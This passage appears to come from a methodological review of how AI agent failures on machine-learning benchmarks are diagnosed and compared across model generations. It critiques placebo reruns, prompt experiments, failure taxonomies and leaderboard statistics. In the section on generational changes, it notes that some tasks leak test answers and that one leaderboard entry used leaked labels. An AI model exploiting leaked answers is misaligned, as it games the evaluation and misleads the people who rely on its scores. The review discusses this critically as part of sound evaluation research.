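A rerun may also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure this with a placebo. They had 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model named one step and a replacement action for it, and the original agent continued from there five times. For the placebo, the agent repeated its original action at the same step and again continued five times.

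When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps with the original action as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, a useless diagnosis could appear to repair more than a quarter of failures. The best model's corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points above the placebo at the steps the model chose.

In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five, compared with none for the placebo. Corrections at both steps helped, so a successful repair doesn't prove that an annotator has found the earliest cause.

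Some failures happen only when two faults occur together. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes steps, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and divides responsibility among those steps. In a synthetic example with two interacting causes, the method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. Because synthetic examples have known answers, they are a good test of the arithmetic, but they are weak evidence of how the method would handle a real transcript.

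None of these three studies is mainly about machine-learning engineering, where such tests would take a lot of computing time. Testing one step of one run with five continuations and five placebos could take 240 machine-hours if the run has a 24-hour limit. The researchers would also have to restore every data file and half-trained model. The experiments on Kaggle competitions instead change an instruction for the whole run.

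### A planning prompt for Codex

Yan and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens based on the differences they had found between people and agents. In it, they told the agent to start with a small working solution, combine several models early, and use K-fold validation, which means training on different parts of the data in turn and testing on the rest. They also warned it against repeating one kind of edit. They gave the agent the prompt at the start of the run, then a list of seven self-check questions every 30 minutes.

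All runs used Codex with the same model, tools, grader and 12-hour budget. The four conditions were no planning prompt, the full planning prompt, one block of its content, and reminders on the same schedule without the planning content. The table gives each run's best score, with two numbers where there were two runs.

| Competition and metric | No prompt | Full prompt | One block | Reminders only |
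|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (error, lower is better) | 0.510 | 0.505, 0.517 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| Transplant survival (higher is better) | 0.675 | 0.670, 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.670 |
| Question quality (higher is better) | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.372 | 0.388 |
| Essay grading (higher is better) | 0.771 | 0.817, 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.796 |
| Brain activity (error, lower is better) | 1.050 | 0.718 | 0.795 | 1.377 |
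| Catheters in X-rays (higher is better) | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.542 | 0.583 |
| Credit default (higher is better) | 0.023 | 0.781 | – | 0.022 |

Scores improved in five of the seven competitions and barely changed in the other two. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to the planning content, and write that reminders without it scored at or below the baseline in every competition. But in their results, reminders alone beat the baseline on question quality, essay grading and X-rays, each time by more than the 0.01 they treat as noise. In essay grading, reminders alone produced more than half of the full prompt's gain.

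The noise estimate is also doubtful. It comes from repeated runs on reading difficulty and transplant survival, where every condition scored about the same. On brain activity, the run with only reminders scored 0.327 worse than the baseline, while the full prompt scored 0.332 better. Either empty reminders greatly worsen the score, or scores in this competition vary by far more than 0.01 between runs.

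The two largest gains started from baselines that barely worked. The X-ray baseline was close to random guessing, and the credit-default baseline scored 0.023 in a run with only five edits. The reminders-only run scored 0.022, so the same fault may have affected both runs. With the full prompt, the agent avoided the problem, perhaps because the prompt asks it to check that its validation metric matches the leaderboard's. That would be a valuable fix, but it would give little evidence about whether planning had been the problem.

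The planning content probably helped, since the full prompt beat reminders alone clearly in four competitions and by less in essay grading. But the prompt combines advice on pacing, validation and ensembles with tips for particular kinds of data, including the names of pretrained language models to try. Any of these could have raised a score. The condition with one block recovered much of the gain in essay grading and brain activity but none in question quality or X-rays, so no single part of the prompt was tested thoroughly enough to attribute the gains to it.

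The prompt changed some behaviours more than others:

- **Moved towards human practice:** Codex re-weighted existing ensembles about one fifth as often, gave ensembles more attention, and made more small edits early in the run.
- **Overshot:** The prompt banned validation on a single held-out split, and Codex stopped using it completely. Top competitors still have one in about a quarter of their versions.
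- **Stayed the same:** Codex already used K-fold averaging and saved the resulting predictions at least as often as people did, so asking for more had no effect.

With the prompt, one measure moved further from the human histories. Yan and colleagues classified each version by the kind of work that made up most of its code, such as training or ensembling. This classification changed at 13% to 14% of steps in human histories, 7.1% in earlier Codex runs and only 2.2% in runs with the prompt. They describe this as behaviour that is not named in the prompt, but the prompt includes an instruction to cycle through validation, features, models and ensembles, and the reminder includes a question about whether the agent has been stuck on one category. The instruction seems to have failed, although a program with a large block of ensemble code could keep the same classification while the agent edited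 other parts.

### Making an agent's ideas more alike

An annotator who sees an agent repeatedly try the same kind of model may label the failure "too few ideas". *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) tested that diagnosis on MLE-bench, first by looking for a correlation and then by changing the prompt.

For the correlation, they collected 11,000 runs by six models on all 75 competitions. They looked at the first five ideas in each run, noted which type of model the agent planned to train, and measured the spread of types with Shannon entropy:

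H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas that use type i. If every idea is a convolutional network, H is 0. If the ideas are split evenly among four types, H is 2 bits.

Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. The models formed two clusters. Agents using o3 or either of the two gpt-oss models tried an average of 3.5 types in their first five ideas, while those using Llama Maverick, Devstral or CWM tried 2.8 and did worse. The stronger models may also write better code, so this comparison can't show that variety caused the difference.

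The scaffold also affected variety. With o3 in AIDE, two types of model made up 70% of first ideas. In the greedy scaffold that Toledo and colleagues designed, the four most common types made up 68%.

For the controlled test, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek R1, in a greedy scaffold and a tree-search scaffold, each on the 22 easiest competitions with ten random seeds. The normal prompts encourage variety, while the altered prompts ask for ideas similar to earlier ones. The altered prompts reduced variety as intended, raising the share of tasks on which agents tried at most two types from 40% to 70%.

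The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in the greedy scaffold and 8.4 in the tree search. The share of valid submissions fell from 98% to 92% and 90%, respectively. Most of the lost submissions came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form. Agents with the altered prompt kept trying to use T5, a pretrained language model, and running out of time. Agents with the normal prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but then succeeded with something else.

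These two competitions account for about half of the lost medals. The other half is three to four percentage points, or roughly eight medals in 220 runs, which could be due to chance in either scaffold alone. The clearest benefit of variety in this experiment is therefore that it keeps an agent from spending the whole run on something it can't implement. "Too few ideas" and "could not get T5 to work" are both reasonable labels for those runs, because fixing either problem might have saved them.

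The altered prompt also removed the scaffold's usual request to start with simple ideas. Without that request, an agent may never build a simple solution to fall back on, which could also explain the missing submissions. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may have had side effects and suggest using one model to propose ideas and another to implement them.

They also conclude that increasing diversity improves performance, but their main experiment only reduced it. Agents that already try several types of model might gain nothing from trying more. In a separate test they varied the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, and the medal rate did not change. They don't report whether the ideas became more varied, so this result is hard to interpret.

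### Recreating the failure in new tasks

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and tries to reproduce a failure. The system adapts a benchmark task and runs the agent. If the agent fails, a language model explains the error and the condition that triggered it. The system then builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, data or output format. Suppose an agent computes the right total from a CSV file but stops without saving the report. A sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the result as JSON. If the agent again computes the answer but saves nothing, the error has recurred.

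An explanation counts as "agent behaviour" if the error recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three. If it recurs in none, the failure is "task-specific", and anything in between is "weak". The agent normally gets three attempts at each sibling, and the sibling counts if the error recurs in any of them.

This last detail makes the two-thirds rule much more lenient than it sounds. Suppose an agent makes an error in 25% of attempts, independently each time. The chance of seeing the error at least once in a sibling's three attempts, which is enough for that sibling to count, is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The chance that at least two of three siblings count is then 3 × 0.58² × 0.42 + 0.58³, or about 62%, so the rule is more likely than not to classify the error as agent behaviour.

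| Chance of the error per attempt | Agent behaviour | Weak | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 25% | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | under 1% |

With one attempt per sibling, the 25% error would pass only 16% of the time. Real attempts at the same task probably resemble one another, so the true figure is probably between 16% and 62%. The table also shows that an error with a 10% chance per attempt can easily get any of the three verdicts, so the agent may still repeat a "task-specific" error on other tasks.

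The language model that judges recurrence can also make mistakes. If the error never recurred but the judge reported it in 10% of attempts, an explanation would still pass 18% of the time. The same model, GPT-5.6-sol, also builds the tasks and writes the explanations, so a misunderstanding at one stage could carry over to the next.

Every sibling contains the suspected trigger, but an agent that often forgets to save its work will do so with or without the trigger. To show that the trigger matters, Huang and colleagues would also need to test similar tasks that lack it.

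Applying the system to 22 combinations of model and scaffold yielded 1,244 failures and 536 descriptions of failure types. These numbers reflect how many failures the system can describe more than how many causes it has tested. The failures fell into 565 groups, of which 361 contain a single failure and only 33 have the "agent behaviour" verdict. Two annotators accepted 90% of a sample of descriptions, which is good evidence that the descriptions match the transcripts, but not that they identify the causes.

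The main recurrence experiment began with 239 explanations, and 119 reached sibling testing. Of these, 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. Of the other 94 plausible explanations, 20 were classified as agent behaviour and 26 as weak. The remaining 48, about half, recurred in no sibling even under the lenient rule. Some of those errors may be rare, but the result is a good reason to distrust a cause inferred from one transcript.

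The findings may not carry over to machine-learning engineering. The original tasks include customer service, data pipelines, web research, law and medicine. In a breakdown covering 16 of the combinations, five tasks produced about 94% of the groups: one banking-support dialogue, two data-pipeline repairs and two general research questions. In a manual check of 20 generated tasks, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. If the system builds the same ambiguity into several sibling tasks, a fault in the grader could look like a recurring mistake by the agent.

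### Which part the repeated failure belongs to

"Agent behaviour" covers both the model and the scaffold, because the same pair attempts every sibling. A scaffold that cuts off long runs could make any model fail to deliver its file in every sibling. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of attempts in the Terminus 2 scaffold, compared with 12% to 13% in three others. Separating the model's effect from the scaffold's would require running the siblings again with another model or in another scaffold.

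In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and edited the scaffold in response to diagnosed failures. They grouped failed runs by apparent cause and had the same model propose small changes to the agent's instructions and controls. They kept a change only if it raised the pass rate on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered it on neither. The model saw transcripts from only one of the two sets.

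Pass rates rose on both sets for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, which cover command-line work, software repair and everyday apps. One edit for MiniMax M2.5 told the agent to create the required output file early and improve it later. In one task, the agent had explored a dataset until the run ended and never written an answer file. With the edited scaffold, it wrote the file and checked it.

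The gains on the second set are probably somewhat inflated, because its results influenced which edits were kept. The acceptance rule also depends only on pass rates, so an edit can be kept even if it doesn't reduce the failure that prompted it.

Even when an edit prevents a failure, a better model might have avoided the failure without the edit. All three models started with nearly the same minimal scaffold on the command-line tasks, but their scaffolds ended up with different edits. Qwen3.5's gained checks for missing software and a rule against repeating failed commands, while GLM-5's gained instructions to make installed tools available in later shell sessions. Some of that variation may be chance, but it suggests that the failures depended on the model as well as on what the scaffold lacked.

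## Comparing failure rates across model generations

A newer model usually fails less often than an older one, and its remaining failures tend to come from harder tasks and later stages of the work. The mix of failure types can therefore change a lot even if the newer model is no worse at anything. MLE-bench is a useful test case because Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and o1-preview on the same 75 competitions, with the same scaffold (AIDE) and time limit.

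### Four stages of an attempt

To win a medal, an agent must submit a file, the file must be valid, and its score must beat the median human entry and then reach the medal threshold. GPT-4o passed these four stages in 70.7%, 54.9%, 14.4% and 8.7% of attempts, and o1-preview in 98.4%, 82.8%, 29.4% and 16.9%. Subtracting each figure from the one before it gives the share of all attempts that failed at that stage. For example, GPT-4o submitted an invalid file in 70.7 − 54.9 = 15.8% of attempts.

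Dividing the 15.8% by GPT-4o's total failure rate of 91.3% gives a failure share of 17%. The conditional failure rate is the chance of failing at a stage after reaching it. Dividing the 15.8% by the 70.7% of attempts that included a submission gives a conditional failure rate of 22%. Each table cell gives GPT-4o's figure, then o1-preview's.

| Where the attempt ended | Failure rate | Failure share | Conditional failure rate |
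|---|---|---|---|
| No submission | 29.3% → 1.6% | 32% → 2% | 29% → 2% |
| Invalid file | 15.8% → 15.6% | 17% → 19% | 22% → 16% |
| Valid, but not above the median | 40.5% → 53.4% | 44% → 64% | 74% → 64% |
| Above the median, but no medal | 5.7% → 12.5% | 6% → 15% | 40% → 43% |

When o1-preview submitted a valid file, it was less likely than the other model to get a mediocre result. But it submitted valid files much more often, so mediocre results rose both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures, from 44% to 64%. The failure shares alone could therefore wrongly suggest that o1-preview was worse at modelling. Its files were also more likely to be valid, even though about 16% of attempts by each model failed because of an invalid file.

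The conditional rates also show where the improvement came from. The medal rate rose by a factor of 1.94, which is the product of the changes at the four stages:

1.39 (submitting) × 1.08 (validity) × 1.35 (beating the median) × 0.95 (going on to a medal) ≈ 1.94

Submitting more often therefore helped about as much as producing better models. The last factor is slightly below 1, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

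GPT-4o may have caused some of o1-preview's failures. AIDE uses a separate model to review the output of each solution, and Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o for this step whichever model they were testing. They expected little effect because the step is mostly about formatting. Still, if GPT-4o misread a training log, an annotator could easily blame o1-preview for the resulting failure.

### What early failures hide

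Overfitting can't be observed when an agent never submits a file. GPT-4o ended 45.1% of its attempts without a valid file, and the published results don't show how good the models it built would have been in those attempts. If all of them would have beaten the median, GPT-4o's failure rate at modelling would be 40.5%. If none would have, it would be 85.6%. The same calculation for o1-preview gives a range from 53.4% to 70.6%, which lies inside GPT-4o's range. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from these counts which agent was better at modelling.

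Using a conditional rate to deal with this means assuming that the missing attempts would have gone like the ones that reached the stage. That is often wrong, because agents tend to fail before that stage on harder tasks. Suppose half the competitions are easy and half are hard, and that for both models, 40% of valid files beat the median on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones. The older model produces valid files in 80% of easy attempts and 20% of hard ones, and the newer model in 90% of both. Of the older model's valid files, 34% beat the median, compared with 25% of the newer model's. The newer model looks worse only because a larger share of its valid files comes from hard competitions.

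Difficulty does vary this much in MLE-bench. On the official leaderboard, o1-preview in AIDE wins medals in 35.9% of attempts at the easiest competitions and 8.5% of attempts at medium-difficulty ones. A better method is to calculate conditional rates separately for each competition, then average them with the same weights for both models. This still fails for competitions where the older model never produced a valid file.

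Another option is to start both models from a later stage, for example by giving them the same working solution to improve. *TasteVal* similarly gave every participant the same coding agent.

Recent studies of frontier agents mostly describe failures that occur late in a task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on two agents that each had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate the question behind an unpublished paper. The agents dropped promising directions based on low-quality or synthetic data, responded to criticism by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. An agent that can't get an experiment to run would have no result to misjudge. No older model attempted these projects, so the findings don't show that judgement has got worse or failed to improve.

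### METR's labels for GPT-4 and o1

Kwa and colleagues compared the failures of two model generations. They randomly sampled 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a November 2023 version, and 32 by o1, and manually gave each run one label. The tasks cover software engineering, cybersecurity and general reasoning as well as machine learning.

| Failure type | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
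| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The share of failures caused by repeating failed actions fell from 39% to 6%. Kwa and colleagues see this as evidence that models have become better at adapting to mistakes. The share caused by premature abandonment rose from 26% to 50%. They warn that o1 succeeds at more tasks, so its failures come from harder ones. They say the rise in abandonment may be due to this or to some peculiarity of o1.

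The fall in repetition is too large to be explained by measuring it as a share of failed runs. For repetition to be equally common across all runs of both models, o1 would have to fail about six times as often as GPT-4, but it fails less often. Sampling error alone is also unlikely to explain the drop, which has a rough 95% confidence interval of 13 to 52 percentage points if the runs are independent.

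The change in abandonment is less clear, because its share of failures would have grown anyway as repetition became rarer. Among failures other than repetition, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A run that ends in a loop also cannot end in early submission, so fixing the loops may have exposed an existing tendency to submit too early. Abandonment may still have become more common across all runs, as it would have if o1 failed more than about half as often as GPT-4. That is likely, but the sample is small.

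The label covers both agents that gave a nonsensical answer partway through and agents that submitted a plausible solution without checking it. A fall in one kind of failure could therefore hide a rise in the other.

The two models also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 ran in modular-public, which prompts the model for a single command and executes it. METR ran o1 in triframe because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from the environment. At each step, triframe has the model write a plan, then three commands based on the plan and three that don't use it. The model scores all six commands twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. Choosing among several commands should make an agent less likely to repeat one that has just failed, so some of the drop from 12 to 2 may be due to the scaffold.

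Examples within modular-public are better evidence that models improved. While fixing a short Python program, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a misplaced backslash and never fixed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made several failed edits to a file, but then succeeded by rewriting the whole file. Kwa and colleagues report that models got better at this kind of recovery from GPT-4o onwards, and GPT-4o also ran in modular-public.

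The transcripts for this wider reading came from groups of tasks on which newer models had improved most, including machine-learning training. Choosing them this way is sensible for finding out what improved, but it would tend to miss anything that stayed the same or got worse.

### What else changes between generations

By April 2026, the best medal rate on the MLE-bench leaderboard was 77.8%, up from 16.9% in the original paper. Almost everything about the runs had changed in the meantime. The table shows selected entries.

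| Scaffold | Main model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 | 8.6% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 50.7% |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 52.0% |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 61.3% |
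| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 61.3% |
| Disarray | Four models together | 24 | 77.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 16 points between two versions of the same scaffold, and in the later version it did better than the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview did in Leeroo. Doubling PiEvolve's time limit added more than nine points. R&D-Agent comes closest to comparing generations in one scaffold. GPT-5 scored 12.7 points higher than o1-preview there with only half the time, so the gain may understate the difference between the two models.

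Equal time limits don't guarantee equal budgets. A slower model can take fewer steps in 24 hours, and a cheaper one can make more attempts for the same money. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of competitions when the best of six attempts counted, about the same as o1-preview with one attempt. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%.

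Faults in the tasks may affect model generations differently. Chan and colleagues list four competitions, 5.3% of the benchmark, whose files leak test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. An agent that exploits all four could gain up to 5.3 percentage points over one that exploits none. The leaderboard marks Disarray as using leaked labels, so the best medal rate without a known leak is 61.3%. In three of the easiest competitions, the top and median scores are almost the same, so a tiny difference in score can separate a medal from a below-median result. Chan and colleagues have postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark, whose failure rates will not be directly comparable with these.

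The leaderboard also counts missing runs as failures for several entries, including PiEvolve and Leeroo. An analyst who converted those scores into failure types would probably record "no submission" for runs that never took place.

Newer models may have seen more of the benchmark during training. Chan and colleagues tested for this in 2024 by rewriting the competition descriptions to make them hard to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, so memory of the competitions apparently gave it little help. They did not extend this finding to future models, which could have learned from later discussions of the same competitions. If a failure type disappears in a newer model, the reason might therefore be familiarity with the task.

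The set of tasks can also grow. Kwa and colleagues included RE-Bench's seven tasks in a suite of 170, which METR uses to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's later version of the suite has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). A change in the overall failure rate from one version to the next could come from the new tasks alone.

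Finally, the people and rules that produce the labels change. Huang and colleagues dropped "debugging" from their list of error modes for CIFAR-10 between the two versions of their paper, so a reader could mistake its absence from the later list for progress. A taxonomy built on an old model's transcripts can also miss the failures of newer models. It may have five categories for malformed commands and none for abandoning a good idea because of bad data.

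### OpenAI's research tasks in 2026

Laboratories have begun to publish success rates for real work, which is less artificial than benchmarks but makes model generations harder to compare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

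Success depended heavily on the type of work. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the figures for technical questions and for building environments in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
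| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

When success rates differ this much between types of task, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in ability. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of its work, and serving code makes up the rest, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agent. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may account for part of the reported gain.

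An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), suggests how the mix of tasks was changing. Agents' work on research and infrastructure code grew between January and August, but technical help and monitoring, the types with the highest success rates, also increased notably. However, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which should lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by estimated length partly corrects for this shift in delegation, but not for the change in task types. To correct for both, OpenAI would need to publish success rates by type and length for March as well as October, and average each month's rates with the same weights.

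According to the September report, OpenAI used an agent judge to classify outcomes and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from the published success rates. If, for example, the judge were uncertain about 20% of tasks and 46% of the rest succeeded, the true success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

The two reports also count successes differently, so joining them into one series would be a problem. In September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, while the November headline rate counts only tasks that agents completed unaided. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that OpenAI updated its methodology between the reports. Naam also adjusts the success rates upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. The published rates don't show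 how many of the remaining failures came from these causes rather than from the models.

### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison would start by rerunning the old model with the new model's scaffold, machine and budget. Both models should also run in the old scaffold, since developers may have tuned the new scaffold to the new model. Rerunning an old model isn't always possible. Kwa and colleagues had to use the closest substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because the original versions were no longer available. A laboratory that expects to make such comparisons should therefore save complete transcripts and output files while a model is still available.

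Both models need to attempt the same version of every task, with the same grader. Researchers should decide which faulty tasks to exclude before they see how either model does on them. Excluding a task afterwards because the new model failed it for a reason that seems unfair would bias the result, unless the researchers examined the old model's failures equally closely.

Researchers comparing two models should build the failure taxonomy from a sample of both models' transcripts, freeze it, and apply it to all runs, including successful ones. For each failure type, they can report the failure rate, the failure share and, if the type belongs to a particular stage, the number of runs that reached that stage. Allowing several labels per run would prevent a common failure from keeping others from being counted, as repetition may have done with abandonment in METR's sample.

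Annotators should not know which model produced a transcript, because someone who expects the newer model to be better may judge the same mistake more leniently in its transcripts. Kwa and colleagues describe neither blind labelling nor a second annotator. Model names are easy to remove, but writing style and the scaffold's messages can still identify a model. Researchers could shuffle the transcripts and ask annotators to guess the model after labelling each one. If they guess much better than chance, the labelling wasn't blind. An automated judge needs the same precautions, and its error rate needs to be measured separately for each model.

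Confidence intervals have to account for similarity between runs on the same task. Chan and colleagues report a standard error of 1.1 points for o1-preview's medal rate, which matches the formula for 1,200 independent attempts. But these were 16 attempts at each of 75 competitions, and an agent that lacks the skill for one competition may fail all 16 attempts. The leaderboard's standard error of 0.6 points measures how much the medal rate varies when agents repeat the same competitions. Neither figure measures how much the result might change with a different set of competitions.

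Kwa and colleagues handle this with a hierarchical bootstrap. They draw families of related tasks at random, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, and recalculate the result, repeating the whole process 10,000 times. MLE-bench also has families of related tasks, such as its separate competitions for English and Russian text normalisation, where an agent that runs out of time on one will probably do so on the other. A comparison of two models should include both models' results on the chosen tasks in each draw, so that a draw with many hard tasks affects them equally.

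A simplified formula shows why the number of tasks matters so much. If both models attempt n unrelated tasks m times each, the standard error of the difference between their failure rates is

SE = √[(τ² + σ²/m) / n]

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true difference across tasks, and σ² is the variance from chance between repeated runs, summed over the two models. If τ is 0.20 and σ² is 0.32, 75 tasks with four runs each give a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 percentage points. The 22 easiest tasks with 16 runs each give about ±10 points, despite using 352 runs per model instead of 300, because repeating runs reduces only the σ² term.

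The larger design would take up to 14,400 GPU-hours, because it needs four passes through MLE-bench with each of two models and one pass takes up to 1,800. Labelling the 600 transcripts would take 200 to 240 hours at the pace of the *AgentRx* annotators. Relabelling stored transcripts from both generations under one scheme takes far less compute because it needs no new runs. It removes differences between annotators and taxonomies, but differences in scaffold, budget and task version remain.
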